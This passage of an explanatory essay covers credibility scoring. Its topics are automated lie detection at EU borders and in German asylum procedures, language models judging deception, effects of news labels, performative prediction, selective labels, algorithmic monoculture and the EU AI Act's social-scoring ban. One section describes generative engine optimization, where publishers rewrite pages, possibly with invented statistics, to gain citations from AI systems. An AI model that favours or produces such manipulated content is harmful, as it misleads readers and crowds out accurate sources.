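Chua expects propagandists to game any such system and calls the result an arms race. Some of the proposed steps would be easy to game, since anyone can publish a corrections policy or invent a staff. Coverage by independent outlets is harder to fake, but honest new sites often lack it too. A check that rewarded age, staff and incoming links would therefore favour established brands, much as lists of trusted sites do.

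Chua also asks who decides which sites are good, whether the Guardian is better than Fox News, and whom to ask about the most authoritative source in Kathmandu. Someone must still choose the steps in a scripted check and their weights, but the script makes those choices visible, so an editor in Kathmandu could object to a particular step and propose another.

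## Software that judges whether a person is telling the truth

Völkerrechtsblog's *AI and Asylum in the EU Legal Framework* explains that asylum cases often lack physical evidence, so much depends on whether the officer believes what the applicant says in the interview. A scripted check like Chua's needs facts that someone can look up, and an asylum case may have none. Some developers have therefore built software that examines how a person looks, sounds or words an answer.

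### The supposed trace of a lie

Software that analyses faces looks for microexpressions, facial movements that last a fraction of a second. Voice analysis looks for signs of strain, such as a higher pitch or longer pauses. Text analysis counts features such as the number of details in a statement.

All three methods assume that lying changes what a person feels or thinks, that the change shows in the face, voice or words, and that honest people show it much less often. The last assumption is the easiest to doubt, because an honest person who is afraid of not being believed may look just as nervous as a liar.

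The psychologist Paul Ekman developed the best-known version of this idea, the leakage theory, in which hidden emotions escape through the face and body. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) cites a recent survey in which deception researchers gave the theory little credit as a way of finding liars, and a 2003 review that found most signs of lying to be faint and unreliable.

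Wording has somewhat better support as a sign of honesty. The most widely accepted claim is that honest accounts contain more details than false ones. Under the "verifiability approach", honest people also offer details that someone could check, while liars avoid them. But a difference between group averages may be little help in judging one person, and an interpreter, a poor memory or trauma could also make an honest account less detailed.

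People are poor lie detectors too. When half the statements are lies, they judge about 54% correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Levine's explanation, truth-default theory, is that people believe each other unless something prompts suspicion. On this theory, the best ways to catch a lie are outside evidence and confessions, not the speaker's manner.

### iBorderCtrl

iBorderCtrl was a research project, funded by the EU with €4.5 million, to automate part of the questioning of travellers. Its developers planned to try it in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, as Meyer (2018), in *AI Lie Detector?*, reported. Before the trip, a traveller would upload a passport, a visa and proof of funds, then answer an animated border guard's questions through a webcam while software looked for microexpressions. At the border, human guards would check suspicious travellers more strictly, according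 to Engadget's *Experimental AI lie detector will help screen EU travelers* (2018). AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl* notes that the project promised to reduce "subjective errors by human agents".

Researchers in Manchester tested the system on 32 people and reported an accuracy of 75%, according to The Intercept (2019). If that means 24 correct verdicts out of 32, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 87%. The group included more men than women, and 22 white Europeans but only 10 people described as Asian or Arabic, so it was far too small to show whether the software worked equally well for everyone. Novara Media's *AI Border Guards are Being Tested at the Edge of Fortress Europe* (2019) describes the same 32 people as the training data. If the researchers tested the software on the people it was trained on, it would probably be less accurate for anyone else.

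Even if the software correctly judged 75% of liars and 75% of honest travellers, it would wrongly flag one honest traveller in four. If fewer than a quarter of all travellers lied, most of the people it flagged would be honest.

The Intercept also tried the system and got a false positive, though a single trial doesn't establish an error rate. Statewatch's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers*, which excerpts the Intercept article, adds that travellers would not usually learn their result. Someone refused entry might never know that the software had played a part.

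#### The fight over the documents

In March 2019 Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, sued for access to iBorderCtrl's ethics report, legal assessment and results. The EU's General Court ruled partly in his favor in December 2021, in case T-158/19. It allowed access to passages about the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general. But it held that information about iBorderCtrl itself, including its false positives and the risk of discrimination, could be withheld to protect commercial interests.

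Breyer appealed, but the Court of Justice refused full access in September 2023 (case C-135/22 P). Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the plaintiff's own account, still counts it as a gain that the court ruled that only the tools and technologies developed in a research project can be trade secrets, not everything about the project.

According to Breyer, the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted that the project had not evaluated how many people the software classed as possible liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some groups. The only published scientific assessments came from Manchester Metropolitan University, a member of the project whose scientists had patented the technology and were selling it through a company. The developers said they did not know which signs the software had learned to treat as deceptive.

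The European Commission replied that independent experts had reviewed the project and confirmed its scientific assumptions, but it would not release their evaluation. The EU later funded another project, TRESSPASS, which again tested ways to assess travellers' sincerity.

### Checking an asylum seeker's account of their origin

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) uses software to check one claim, where an applicant comes from. *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the federal government's answer to parliament from November 2023, describes how it works. An applicant records about two minutes of speech, usually when applying for asylum. The dialect program, DIAS, estimates how likely it is that the person is speaking Dari, Farsi or a dialect from one of five Arabic groups. The result goes into the applicant's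 file, and the officer can use it to prepare questions for the interview.

Dialect analysis has a firmer basis than microexpression analysis because dialects do differ between regions. But a person's dialect does not establish their nationality. People speak Levantine Arabic in both Syria and Lebanon, so DIAS could not expose a Lebanese applicant who claimed to be Syrian. An honest applicant who grew up abroad might also have the "wrong" dialect.

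BAMF also uses a program that compares Arabic names with a collection of about a billion names to suggest a country of origin. The table shows how often each program's report supported what the applicant had said.

| Program and period | Times used | Supported the applicant | Did not support the applicant | No usable indication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect, 2022 | 29,632 | 78% | 22% | – |
| Dialect, first half of 2023 | 22,947 | 81% | 19% | – |
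| Names, 2022 | 27,385 | 26% | 25% | 49% |
| Names, first half of 2023 | 16,654 | 24% | 27% | 49% |

The government warns that staff recorded these percentages by hand, which limits their reliability. The figures also don't show who was telling the truth when a report contradicted an applicant.

In tests, DIAS recognized about 80% of Arabic dialects correctly in 2017 and about 87% in 2023. When members of parliament asked how often its results were wrong, the government answered that there was no "error rate" in that sense, because a result is only one hint among several.

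A rough calculation shows why an error rate would still be useful. Suppose DIAS misidentifies 13% of honest applicants, each of these errors produces an unsupportive report, and every false claim does too. Let x be the share of applicants who are honest. To match the 19% of unsupportive reports in early 2023:

0.13 × x + (1 − x) = 0.19

This gives x ≈ 0.93, so out of 100 applicants, 93 would be honest. DIAS would contradict about 12 of them, along with the 7 dishonest applicants, so nearly two-thirds of the unsupportive reports would be about honest people. The true share could be higher or lower, since real recordings differ from test recordings and some errors might not contradict the applicant's story. Still, an officer who treated an unsupportive report as proof of a lie would often be wrong.

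The software is aimed at people without identity documents, who made up 65% of first-time applicants in 2025, according to a government answer published by the Bundestag, the German parliament. The share was above 90% among applicants from Somalia, Eritrea and Guinea, whose main languages DIAS does not cover. Missing papers are weak evidence of a false claim, since 44% of applicants without them received protection, not counting applications that BAMF rejected on formal grounds.

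In *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, Mrkaja (2025) calls BAMF's AI tools expensive, error-prone and seldom helpful. In a legal analysis of DIAS, Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that the lack of information about such systems makes it hard for the people affected to challenge their use.

### Where AI stands in asylum decisions

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence in asylum procedures in the EU* (2025) reports that several EU countries use AI to recognize dialects, as DIAS does, and that some use it to transcribe speech, convert names into the Latin alphabet or match cases. EuroMeSCo (2025) cites an EU study that found seven member states and Switzerland had used language analysis to determine origin, though "language analysis" can also include reports by human linguists. None of these tools judges whether an applicant's whole story is true.

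Since 2022, Germany's migration office, BAMF, has used a program that searches the transcripts of asylum interviews for information relevant to security, such as evidence of serious crimes. The program highlights passages, and staff decide whether to report them. The office doesn't tell applicants that AI is involved and keeps no statistics on the program's errors. The program doesn't assess whether applicants are telling the truth, but the same transcripts could be fed to one that scored credibility.

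Governments want to use more AI in this area. European Student Think Tank's *Automating Asylum* (2026) quotes a January 2026 EU strategy that promotes digital tools to improve the "quality, consistency and timeliness" of decisions. In Germany, *Künstliche Intelligenz in Visumverfahren und Migrationsverwaltung* (2025) sets out key points for a planned law meant to let BAMF and other authorities use AI in their work.

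In June 2025, a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly unanimously adopted a draft resolution calling for a ban on automated credibility assessments and emotion recognition in asylum procedures, which it said "lack scientific validity" (PACE, 2025). The assembly can't make binding law, and the EU's AI Act has its own rules for such systems. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency is studying how authorities use AI in practice (FRA, *Use of artificial intelligence in asylum and immigration procedures*).

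### Language models as lie detectors

A general-purpose language model can judge a statement without special training. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 experiments in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. Markowitz and Levine varied the type and length of the conversation, the share of lies, the model's assigned persona, and whether it received video or only sound, creating more than 19,000 AI judges in total.

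The model's readiness to believe people depended heavily on the setting. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports that in one experiment it correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, so it called about four in five honest people liars. With equal numbers of lies and truths, its overall accuracy would have been about 53%. The model leaned towards believing people when they talked about their friends, and it was most accurate there, with 57.7% of its verdicts correct. Telling it to act as an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference.

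Newer models did little better in a 2026 experiment by Markowitz and Levine. They collected 700 written statements, including hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Four models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged each statement under seven theories of deception. For half of the 39,200 judgments, the model also received passages from academic work on the theory.

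The models' average accuracy was 54.6%, about the same as people's, and the extra reading did not improve it. Accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8% across theories, but the share of statements the models judged truthful ranged from 32% under the verifiability approach to 88% under truth-default theory. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory did not help the models find better evidence of lying, but gave them a rule to follow when they had no evidence.

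The effect on honest people can be very large. If half of all statements are lies:

share of honest people believed = accuracy + share of all statements believed − 0.5

Suppose software based on either of those theories were 55% accurate. It would wrongly label 7% of honest people as liars under the more trusting theory and 63% under the more suspicious one. An agency that compared only accuracy would miss this difference.

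Markowitz and Levine cite a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues in which a model reached nearly 80% accuracy on statements from real trials, but was only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Many of the trial statements were labeled using the trials' outcomes, so a model could score well partly by predicting whom a court would believe. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better than those tested, but if a short statement contains few signs of whether it is true, a more capable model cannot extract much more from it.

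### What people do with the verdict

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, tested whether software makes people readier to call others liars. They asked volunteers to write one true and one false statement about their plans for the weekend and paid them for convincing lies. They then trained a version of BERT, a Google language model, on 1,536 of these statements.

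A separate group of 2,040 people judged one statement each. They knew that half the statements were lies, earned a bonus for a correct answer, and knew that an accusation could cost the writer money. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 510. One group had no software, and another always saw the software's verdict. A third could buy the verdict for £0.05. The fourth could also pay for it, but the researchers withheld the verdict and refunded the fee.

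The table omits the fourth group. The two middle columns follow from the published accuracy and accusation rates.

| | Statements called lies | Liars accused | Honest writers accused | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without software | 19% | 16% | 23% | 46% |
| People always shown the verdict | 30% | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| People who could buy the verdict | 32% | 33% | 31% | 51% |
| Software alone | 64% | 81% | 47% | 67% |

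Without software, people seldom accused anyone. Seeing the software's verdict made them more willing to, and when everyone saw it, almost all the additional accusations were against liars. When people had to buy the verdict, they accused more honest writers as well.

About a third of the people who could buy the software's verdict did so. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of these buyers made an accusation, compared with 40% of the group that saw the verdict automatically. The buyers don't seem to have been unusually suspicious. In the group that never received the verdict, those who asked for it accused 28% of writers and the others accused 21%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

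The researchers suggest that accusers can shift some of the responsibility to the software. Buyers may also have trusted it more, since people were more likely to ask for it if they thought it was better than they were at spotting lies. In either case, an officer who chooses to consult such a tool may follow it more closely than one who receives its verdict by default. The experiment can't show how far this applies to asylum officers, who have more evidence and whose mistakes can do far more harm than the loss of a small bonus.

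### Could a weak detector still beat an interviewer?

The best argument for these tools is that human judgment is also poor. In the weekend experiment, the software was right 67% of the time and unaided people 46%. Human decisions can also vary widely between offices. According to figures published by the Deutscher Bundestag, in 2025 BAMF's office in Trier granted protection to 70% of ethnic Turkish applicants from Turkey, and one of its Berlin offices to 15%, leaving aside formal decisions. Each had decided about 600 such cases. The offices may have received different kinds of cases, but a gap this large suggests an applicant's chances may also depend on who hears the story. Software would at least apply the same rule to everyone, and von Schenk and colleagues point out that an agency could test and certify it before use.

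However, the human figures come from people who saw only a short statement or recording. An asylum officer can ask follow-up questions, compare an account with reports about the country and examine documents. According to truth-default theory, these kinds of outside evidence are the most useful, so officers may do much better than 46% or 54%. The software's 67% may also fall when the subject changes, because it was trained on stories about weekend plans, not accounts of persecution told through an interpreter.

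Using one program everywhere could also concentrate its errors on the same people, as with any shared score. If those people came mostly from one region, the result would resemble testimonial injustice.

A fair comparison between officers and the software would use real interviews. An agency could run the software on recordings and keep its verdicts sealed so that they couldn't influence officers' decisions. When later evidence, such as a genuine passport, showed whether an applicant had told the truth, researchers could compare the officer's judgment with the software's.

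The study would have to be far larger than iBorderCtrl's test. Suppose officers working alone were right 54% of the time and officers with the software were right 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,060 interviews in each group where they knew whether the person was lying. They would need more interviews to measure errors separately for honest applicants, for each language and for people with trauma. They would also have to test officers and software together, because in the weekend experiment, people who saw the software's verdict did worse than the software alone.

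The hardest part would be finding out who told the truth. A passport can show where someone comes from, but seldom whether the police tortured them. Cases with proof may also differ from the rest, and officials rarely learn what happened to people they wrongly sent back, which is another example of selective labels.

Court rulings are an imperfect measure of whether an officer judged an applicant's honesty correctly, because courts can overturn a decision for other reasons. Members of the German parliament calculated that in the first half of 2025, courts overturned 42% of the BAMF decisions on Iranian applicants that they reviewed on the merits. The government replied that high reversal rates often reflect later changes in the facts, such as a worse situation in the home country.

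Dialect recognition would be much easier to test. BAMF could look for applicants whose genuine passports turned up after they had recorded a speech sample, and count how often the DIAS result had contradicted a true account of their origin.

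## How scores change what people say, publish and believe

In the experiment on weekend plans, a verdict from lie-detection software made people more willing to accuse others. Credibility scores may also change what readers believe, how people present themselves, which sources get a chance to prove their worth, and how many independent judges a person faces. Experiments have measured some effects on readers and on the people being scored. The evidence for the last two effects comes mainly from mathematical models.

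### What readers do with a label

A label on a news site could steer readers towards better sites or make them doubt a false story. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested both effects with NewsGuard's browser extension, which at the time put green and red shields beside links in search results and social media feeds. In summer 2020 they surveyed 3,337 Americans and encouraged a randomly chosen group to install the extension. They also tracked the web visits of 968 participants.

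After three to four weeks, the labels had made no detectable difference to how much unreliable news people read, to their trust in the media, or to their belief in six false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to detect an effect on reading of about 9% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ.

More than 65% of the participants tracked had visited no unreliable sites in the weeks before the experiment, so most had little room to improve. Among the tenth with the worst news diets, the average NewsGuard score of what they read rose by 5.4% while the labels were active, and was 8.6% above its original level in the two weeks after the free service ended. Aslett and colleagues suggest that these readers had learned which sites to avoid. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance and also looked at many other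 groups, so the result could be due to chance.

A label that readers can ignore therefore probably harms a wrongly rated publisher less than an advertiser or chatbot that applies the score on readers' behalf.

Corrections attached to a particular post have clearer effects. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that once X attached a note, a post gained 13.5% fewer additional views and 44.1% fewer additional likes than it otherwise would have. Total views fell by only 5.5%, because many people had already seen the post. These figures don't measure whether the notes changed what people believed.

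AI verdicts may influence belief more directly. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines. Some saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline, others saw a political bias label from the service Ground News, and a control group saw neither. People's ratings closely followed ChatGPT's verdicts, while the number of likes and shares made no significant difference.

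The choice of headlines may explain part of this pattern, since people may have found the ones ChatGPT called accurate more plausible anyway. The comparison with institutions is also weak, because the Ground News labels describe political bias rather than whether a headline is true. On average, those labels raised accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's verdicts did.

If people follow such verdicts, they will also adopt the mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 checked 40 headlines. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but it labelled 20% of the true ones false and gave no definite verdict on another 65%. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but readers who trusted its verdicts would have learned to doubt true news as well as false news.

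### Predictions that change what they predict

People also respond to scores about themselves. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews a theory that Juan Perdomo and others founded in 2020. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, an app that predicts light traffic on a road can lead so many drivers to take it that the road fills up.

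A credit score can instead help to make itself true. Suppose a lender charges more when it predicts a higher risk of default, and the extra cost makes default more likely:

actual risk = 5% + 0.5 × predicted risk

If the lender predicts that 5% of these borrowers will default, 7.5% do. It raises its prediction to 7.5%, charges more, and sees 8.75% default. The predictions eventually settle at 10%, because 5% + 0.5 × 10% = 10%. The lender's records now match its predictions, although the same borrowers would default only half as often at the lowest interest rate.

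Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this a stable point and compare it to an echo chamber, because the data no longer give the lender a reason to change its model. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate predictions are always possible in such situations but shows that they are often undesirable. A score that is checked against outcomes can therefore pass that check partly because it has made people's lives worse.

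#### Improving or only looking better

A borrower who starts paying bills on time becomes a better risk, while one who puts off moving house to protect a SCHUFA score only looks like one. A lender can distinguish the two responses by checking whether defaults fall as scores rise. If they don't, borrowers have learned to imitate the signals of a good risk, and the score has become less informative. Ratings of news sites are harder to check this way because news sites have no outcome comparable to a loan default.

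There is good evidence that people adapt to being assessed by AI, although it comes from job and college applications. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, and found that people presented themselves as more analytical when they expected AI to assess them. On a seven-point scale of how analytically they worked, participants in one study rated themselves 5.42 on average with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with AI.

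With a cut-off of 6 points, 27% of participants would have qualified only under AI assessment. This figure may overstate the effect, because people's answers can vary between occasions even with the same assessor.

The participants were responding to a guess about what AI rewards. When the researchers asked them to consider that the guess might be wrong, the difference in behavior between AI and human assessment disappeared. Keeping a formula secret may therefore not stop people from adapting to what they think it rewards, and those who guess wrong could harm their own chances.

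Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write picture captions and told each of them whether ChatGPT or a person would grade the work. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions in less time and were about twice as likely to use outside tools. Their captions were lower in quality than others of the same length, but not necessarily worse overall, since the extra length may have improved them.

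### Publishers that write for AI systems

Publishers have begun to adapt their pages for AI search too, a practice called generative engine optimization. Digiday's *Dow Jones, Business Insider and other publishers on AI-driven search* (2026) reports a survey of 40 people who work in publishing. In late 2025, 30% said their companies used question-and-answer formats to attract AI systems, and 27% said their companies had restructured the data that describes their pages to machines. But 53% either said their companies were not optimizing for AI search or did not know what the practice was.

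The popular techniques may not work. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) studied 468,037 citations by ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. For each feature, the table shows how many more citations pages with it received than pages without it, first across all websites and then within the same website.

| Feature | Across websites | Within the same website |
|---|---|---|
| Block of frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
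| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Machine-readable markup | +7.5% | −5.3% |

None of the differences within websites was statistically significant. The features seem to help only because they are common on websites that AI systems cite often for other reasons. Within a website, text that closely matched users' questions did tend to get more citations. But the questions were about home internet and business software, so news sites might show a different pattern.

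Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies and found no technique that reliably makes pages easier for AI systems to find. Once a system has found a page, rewriting the page can still increase its share of the answer. In the field's founding experiment, researchers gave a model five pages and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's share, weighted by position, from 19.3% to 27.2%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%.

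The researchers did not strictly require the added statistics to be true. Pradhan and Goley's finding that models give weight to impossible statistics suggests that invented numbers could also work. When one page gains a larger share of visibility, other pages lose some of theirs. When the page ranked fifth added citations, its visibility rose by 115% and the top page's fell by 30%. An accurate publisher could therefore lose visibility to one whose pages only look well researched.

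### Do scores make people censor themselves?

Someone who fears a bad score might stop posting, avoid certain subjects or say what others want to hear. Studies of platforms find little evidence that people post less, but better evidence that they conform.

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) measured how much X users posted in the four weeks before and after a Community Note appeared on one of their posts. The comparison group was users whose posts had received notes that X never showed to the public. The two groups totaled 19,854 accounts. After a first public note, users' posting changed by −0.1%, with a margin of error from −2.7% to +2.6%.

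The quarter of authors who had posted the most misleading material posted 10.2% more after a note. This result held when the researchers corrected for testing many characteristics. But they used a GPT model to classify posts as misleading, so the finding depends on another credibility score.

By contrast, earlier studies cited in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) found that authors posted less after receiving a note. But authors may often receive notes when they are unusually active, in which case their posting would fall afterwards even without a note. A comparison group like the one Chuai and colleagues used helps separate the two explanations.

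A score may have little effect on authors who do not know about it. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Filtering offensive content did not change how users behaved. The paper also describes a Facebook study in which users became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook deleted one of theirs, but not after Facebook filtered one from view. Facebook notified users only of deletions, which may explain the difference.

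Fear of being seen may also do less than expected to keep people from engaging with content that could hurt their reputation. X now hides the names of people who like a post from everyone except its author. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) found that this did not increase engagement with such content.

Counting posts or likes can miss subtler self-censorship. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), for instance, defines self-censorship as a lasting fall in posting that is steeper than the monthly changes of 95% of users. Someone who posts as often as before but avoids writing about immigration or abortion would not count as self-censoring.

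The strongest evidence of conformity comes from Community Notes, where raters' estimated viewpoints shifted after Twitter began to reward them for matching the eventual verdict. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the estimates shifted more for established raters than for newcomers, so new arrivals probably don't explain the whole change, although other changes at Twitter might. Posts on controversial topics also received fewer notes than other posts after the rule took effect.

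### Sources that never get a chance

Selective labels can also make a score seem correct, because nobody sees how the people it rejects would have turned out. This happens outside lending too. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of hiring, where a rejected applicant never gets the chance to do the job. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where nobody learns whether a defendant kept in jail would have come to court.

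The same thing could happen to two new local news sites that each get 90% of their stories right. A platform has no record of their accuracy, so it bases their first scores on superficial details and gives each score as much weight as a record of ten earlier stories. Site A starts at 62% and site B at 58%. The platform shows only sites that score at least 60% and checks only the stories it shows, so site B's score stays at 58%.

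| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| First score | 62% | 58% |
| Stories shown and checked | 100 | 0 |
| Accurate stories among them | 90 | – |
| New score | (6.2 + 90) / 110 = 87% | 58% |

A single accurate story would have raised B's score to 6.8 / 11 = 62%, enough for the platform to start showing it. Instead, the platform's records show that A deserved its place and contain no sign of a mistake about B. If the platform had scored an unreliable site too high, it would have seen the errors and lowered the score. The platform therefore tends to correct scores that are too high, but can leave scores that are too low in place indefinitely.

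Statistical corrections cannot always solve this. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard methods often fail even when the data include everything the original decision-makers knew.

The problem should be less severe for news than for loans, because a hidden site still publishes stories that a fact-checker can read. It is worse for signals that require an audience, such as links from other sites. Chen and Koudas found that pages linked from more sites received more AI citations, but they measured the links after the citations, so either may have led to the other.

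They also found that AI systems' choices among pages of the same website changed considerably over ten weeks, so one page's early lead is often temporary. This may not be true of whole websites, since ChatGPT tended to choose websites it already recognized.

### Five judges or one

A source that one platform hides may still find readers on another, provided the platforms judge independently. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, removes this second chance. Suppose five judges each wrongly refuse 10% of honest people. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same person is:

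0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

If five judges each refuse 1 person in 10, and all use the same score and threshold, 1 person in 10 would be refused by all five. If they shared a verdict in half of all cases and judged independently in the rest, about 1 person in 20 would be.

Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Different language models' ratings of news sites correlate at 0.79 on average, which suggests substantial overlap, but that figure cannot be used directly in this calculation because it reflects shared correct judgments as well as shared errors.

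*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than each decision-maker's own judgment. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one candidate, and the second firm must choose from those who remain.

The same reasoning applies to two editors who each have time to investigate one of three tips, only one of which is true. The second editor must choose a tip that the first editor did not. Each editor's own ranking puts the true tip first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. Shared software puts it first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

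With the software, the editors investigate the top two tips on one list, so they find the true one 70% + 15% = 85% of the time. When the editors work independently, the first finds it 60% of the time. If the first editor misses it, the second has a 70% chance of picking it from the remaining two tips. Together they succeed 60% + 40% × 70% = 88% of the time. They do better without the software, even though it is more accurate than the first editor, because the second editor judges the remaining tips afresh.

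Each editor still has a reason to use the software. If the other editor uses it and each is equally likely to go first, an editor finds the true tip 42.5% of the time by also using it and 40.5% of the time by relying on their own judgment. Both would therefore choose the software, although they would do better together if neither used it.

The loss in this example is only three percentage points, and it would disappear if the software were accurate enough. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. These results are mathematical and do not show how often real lenders, platforms or newsrooms lose accuracy by sharing a score.

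Independent judges can also expose each other's mistakes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that if one decision-maker refuses a person, another might accept them, and the outcome then becomes known. Using this evidence to correct a score requires strong assumptions, for instance about why the decision-makers differ. If every lender uses the same score and threshold, they all refuse the same people, and no lender learns whether those people would have repaid.

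## What the law forbids and how a score can be contested

Legal protection matters most when everyone uses the same score. The European Union bans a narrow class of scores. For other scores, people in Europe and the United States have rights to be notified, to be given reasons and to appeal. These rights help far more when a score relies on a wrong fact than when it draws a wrong conclusion.

### The European ban on social scoring

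Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited social scoring since February 2, 2025. The ban applies only if a company or authority sells, deploys or uses an AI system that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted characteristics. The score must also lead to worse treatment, either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or out of proportion to what the person did.

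The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which do not bind the courts, interpret these conditions broadly. A ranking or label counts as a score, and the ban covers private companies as well as governments. It can apply when one organization produces the score and another uses it. It can also apply when a human makes the final decision, as long as the AI's output played a sufficiently important part. An extra inspection counts as worse treatment.

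In one of the Commission's examples, a municipality rates how trustworthy its residents are. It marks them down for late library books, rubbish left out on the wrong day and too little volunteering, then withdraws benefits from those with low scores. The ban covers this system but not most credibility scores. The guidelines do not discuss every system in the table, so some of the answers are interpretations.

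| Score | Under the ban? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard's rating of a publisher | No | It rates an organization, not a person |
| A platform's trust score for its users | No, if it serves safety on that platform | Selling the score to a lender could change the answer |
| SCHUFA's credit score | No, if the data are relevant to credit | Points for time at an address are the most debatable |
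| An army's grade for an informant | No | The Act excludes purely military uses |
| Lie detection in a single asylum interview | Probably not | One interview may not be "a certain period of time" |

The SCHUFA case depends on what "relevant" means. SCHUFA says a recent move helps predict payment difficulties. But the Commission's guidelines list having an internet connection among the facts with no apparent connection to welfare fraud, without considering whether it predicts fraud. If correlation were enough to make a fact relevant, almost any fact about a person could qualify. Otherwise, a lender needs some further reason to treat moving house as relevant to paying bills. The guidelines also cite the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which forbids lenders to take information from social networks when they assess a borrower.

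Authorities have hardly applied the ban on social scoring. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives August 2, 2026, as the start of enforcement and notes a lack of practical experience. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found no announced enforcement action over social scoring. Several countries had not appointed all their supervisory authorities by the summer, according to the think tank's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

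### China's lists and its "credit repair"

China's government does not give every citizen a single national social score, though many people believe it does. The consultancy MS Advisory describes local pilot schemes and measures that differ by place and industry. Much of the system consists of blacklists, which bring penalties, and "redlists", which bring rewards. The best-known blacklist names people who have failed to obey court judgments, usually by not paying, and can keep them off flights and high-speed trains.

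The Leiden dissertation *Trust is good, control is better* traces the social credit system to the Communist Party's wish to make trustworthiness measurable after a perceived moral crisis, and finds that officials often carried out this vision in ways that clashed with it. Current policy focuses on businesses. In March 2026 the government published an *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*. A draft national law on social credit came out in November 2022, but the law firm CMS has seen no news of it since.

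A blacklist can harm people even if it doesn't reduce them to a single number, as when a debtor is barred from trains over a debt that has little to do with travel. The European ban might not cover a similar list. If clerks compiled it from court records, it would involve no AI, and other laws would have to deal with it.

China also has formal ways to remove a record, known as credit repair. Companies can apply to have negative entries removed from public databases under rules that took effect on April 1, 2026 (CMS, *Regulatory Update of the Credit Repair Mechanism*, 2025). For individuals, the People's Bank of China offered a one-off removal of late-payment records from its credit-reporting system. The late payment had to date from 2020 to 2025 and involve no more than 10,000 yuan, and the borrower had to repay the overdue amount in full by March 31, 2026.

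This kind of repair gives people a reason to pay their debts and a way to restore their score afterwards. Someone who never owed the money needs a correction instead, because they would have to pay a stranger's debt to qualify for repair.

### Seven steps to a corrected score

To overturn a score, a person may have to learn that it exists, see the data behind it, learn the reasons for it, correct false data, dispute the conclusion drawn from true data, reach a human who can change the decision, and make sure everyone who used the old score is told of the change. If a case required all seven steps and 80% of the people who reached each step completed it, about 21% (0.8⁷) would complete them all.

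Wrong data and wrong inferences need different remedies. The woman in Berlin who disputes a phone company's entry in her SCHUFA file is arguing about a fact. If she is right, SCHUFA can delete the entry and recalculate her score, but it is hard to prove that a contract does not exist.

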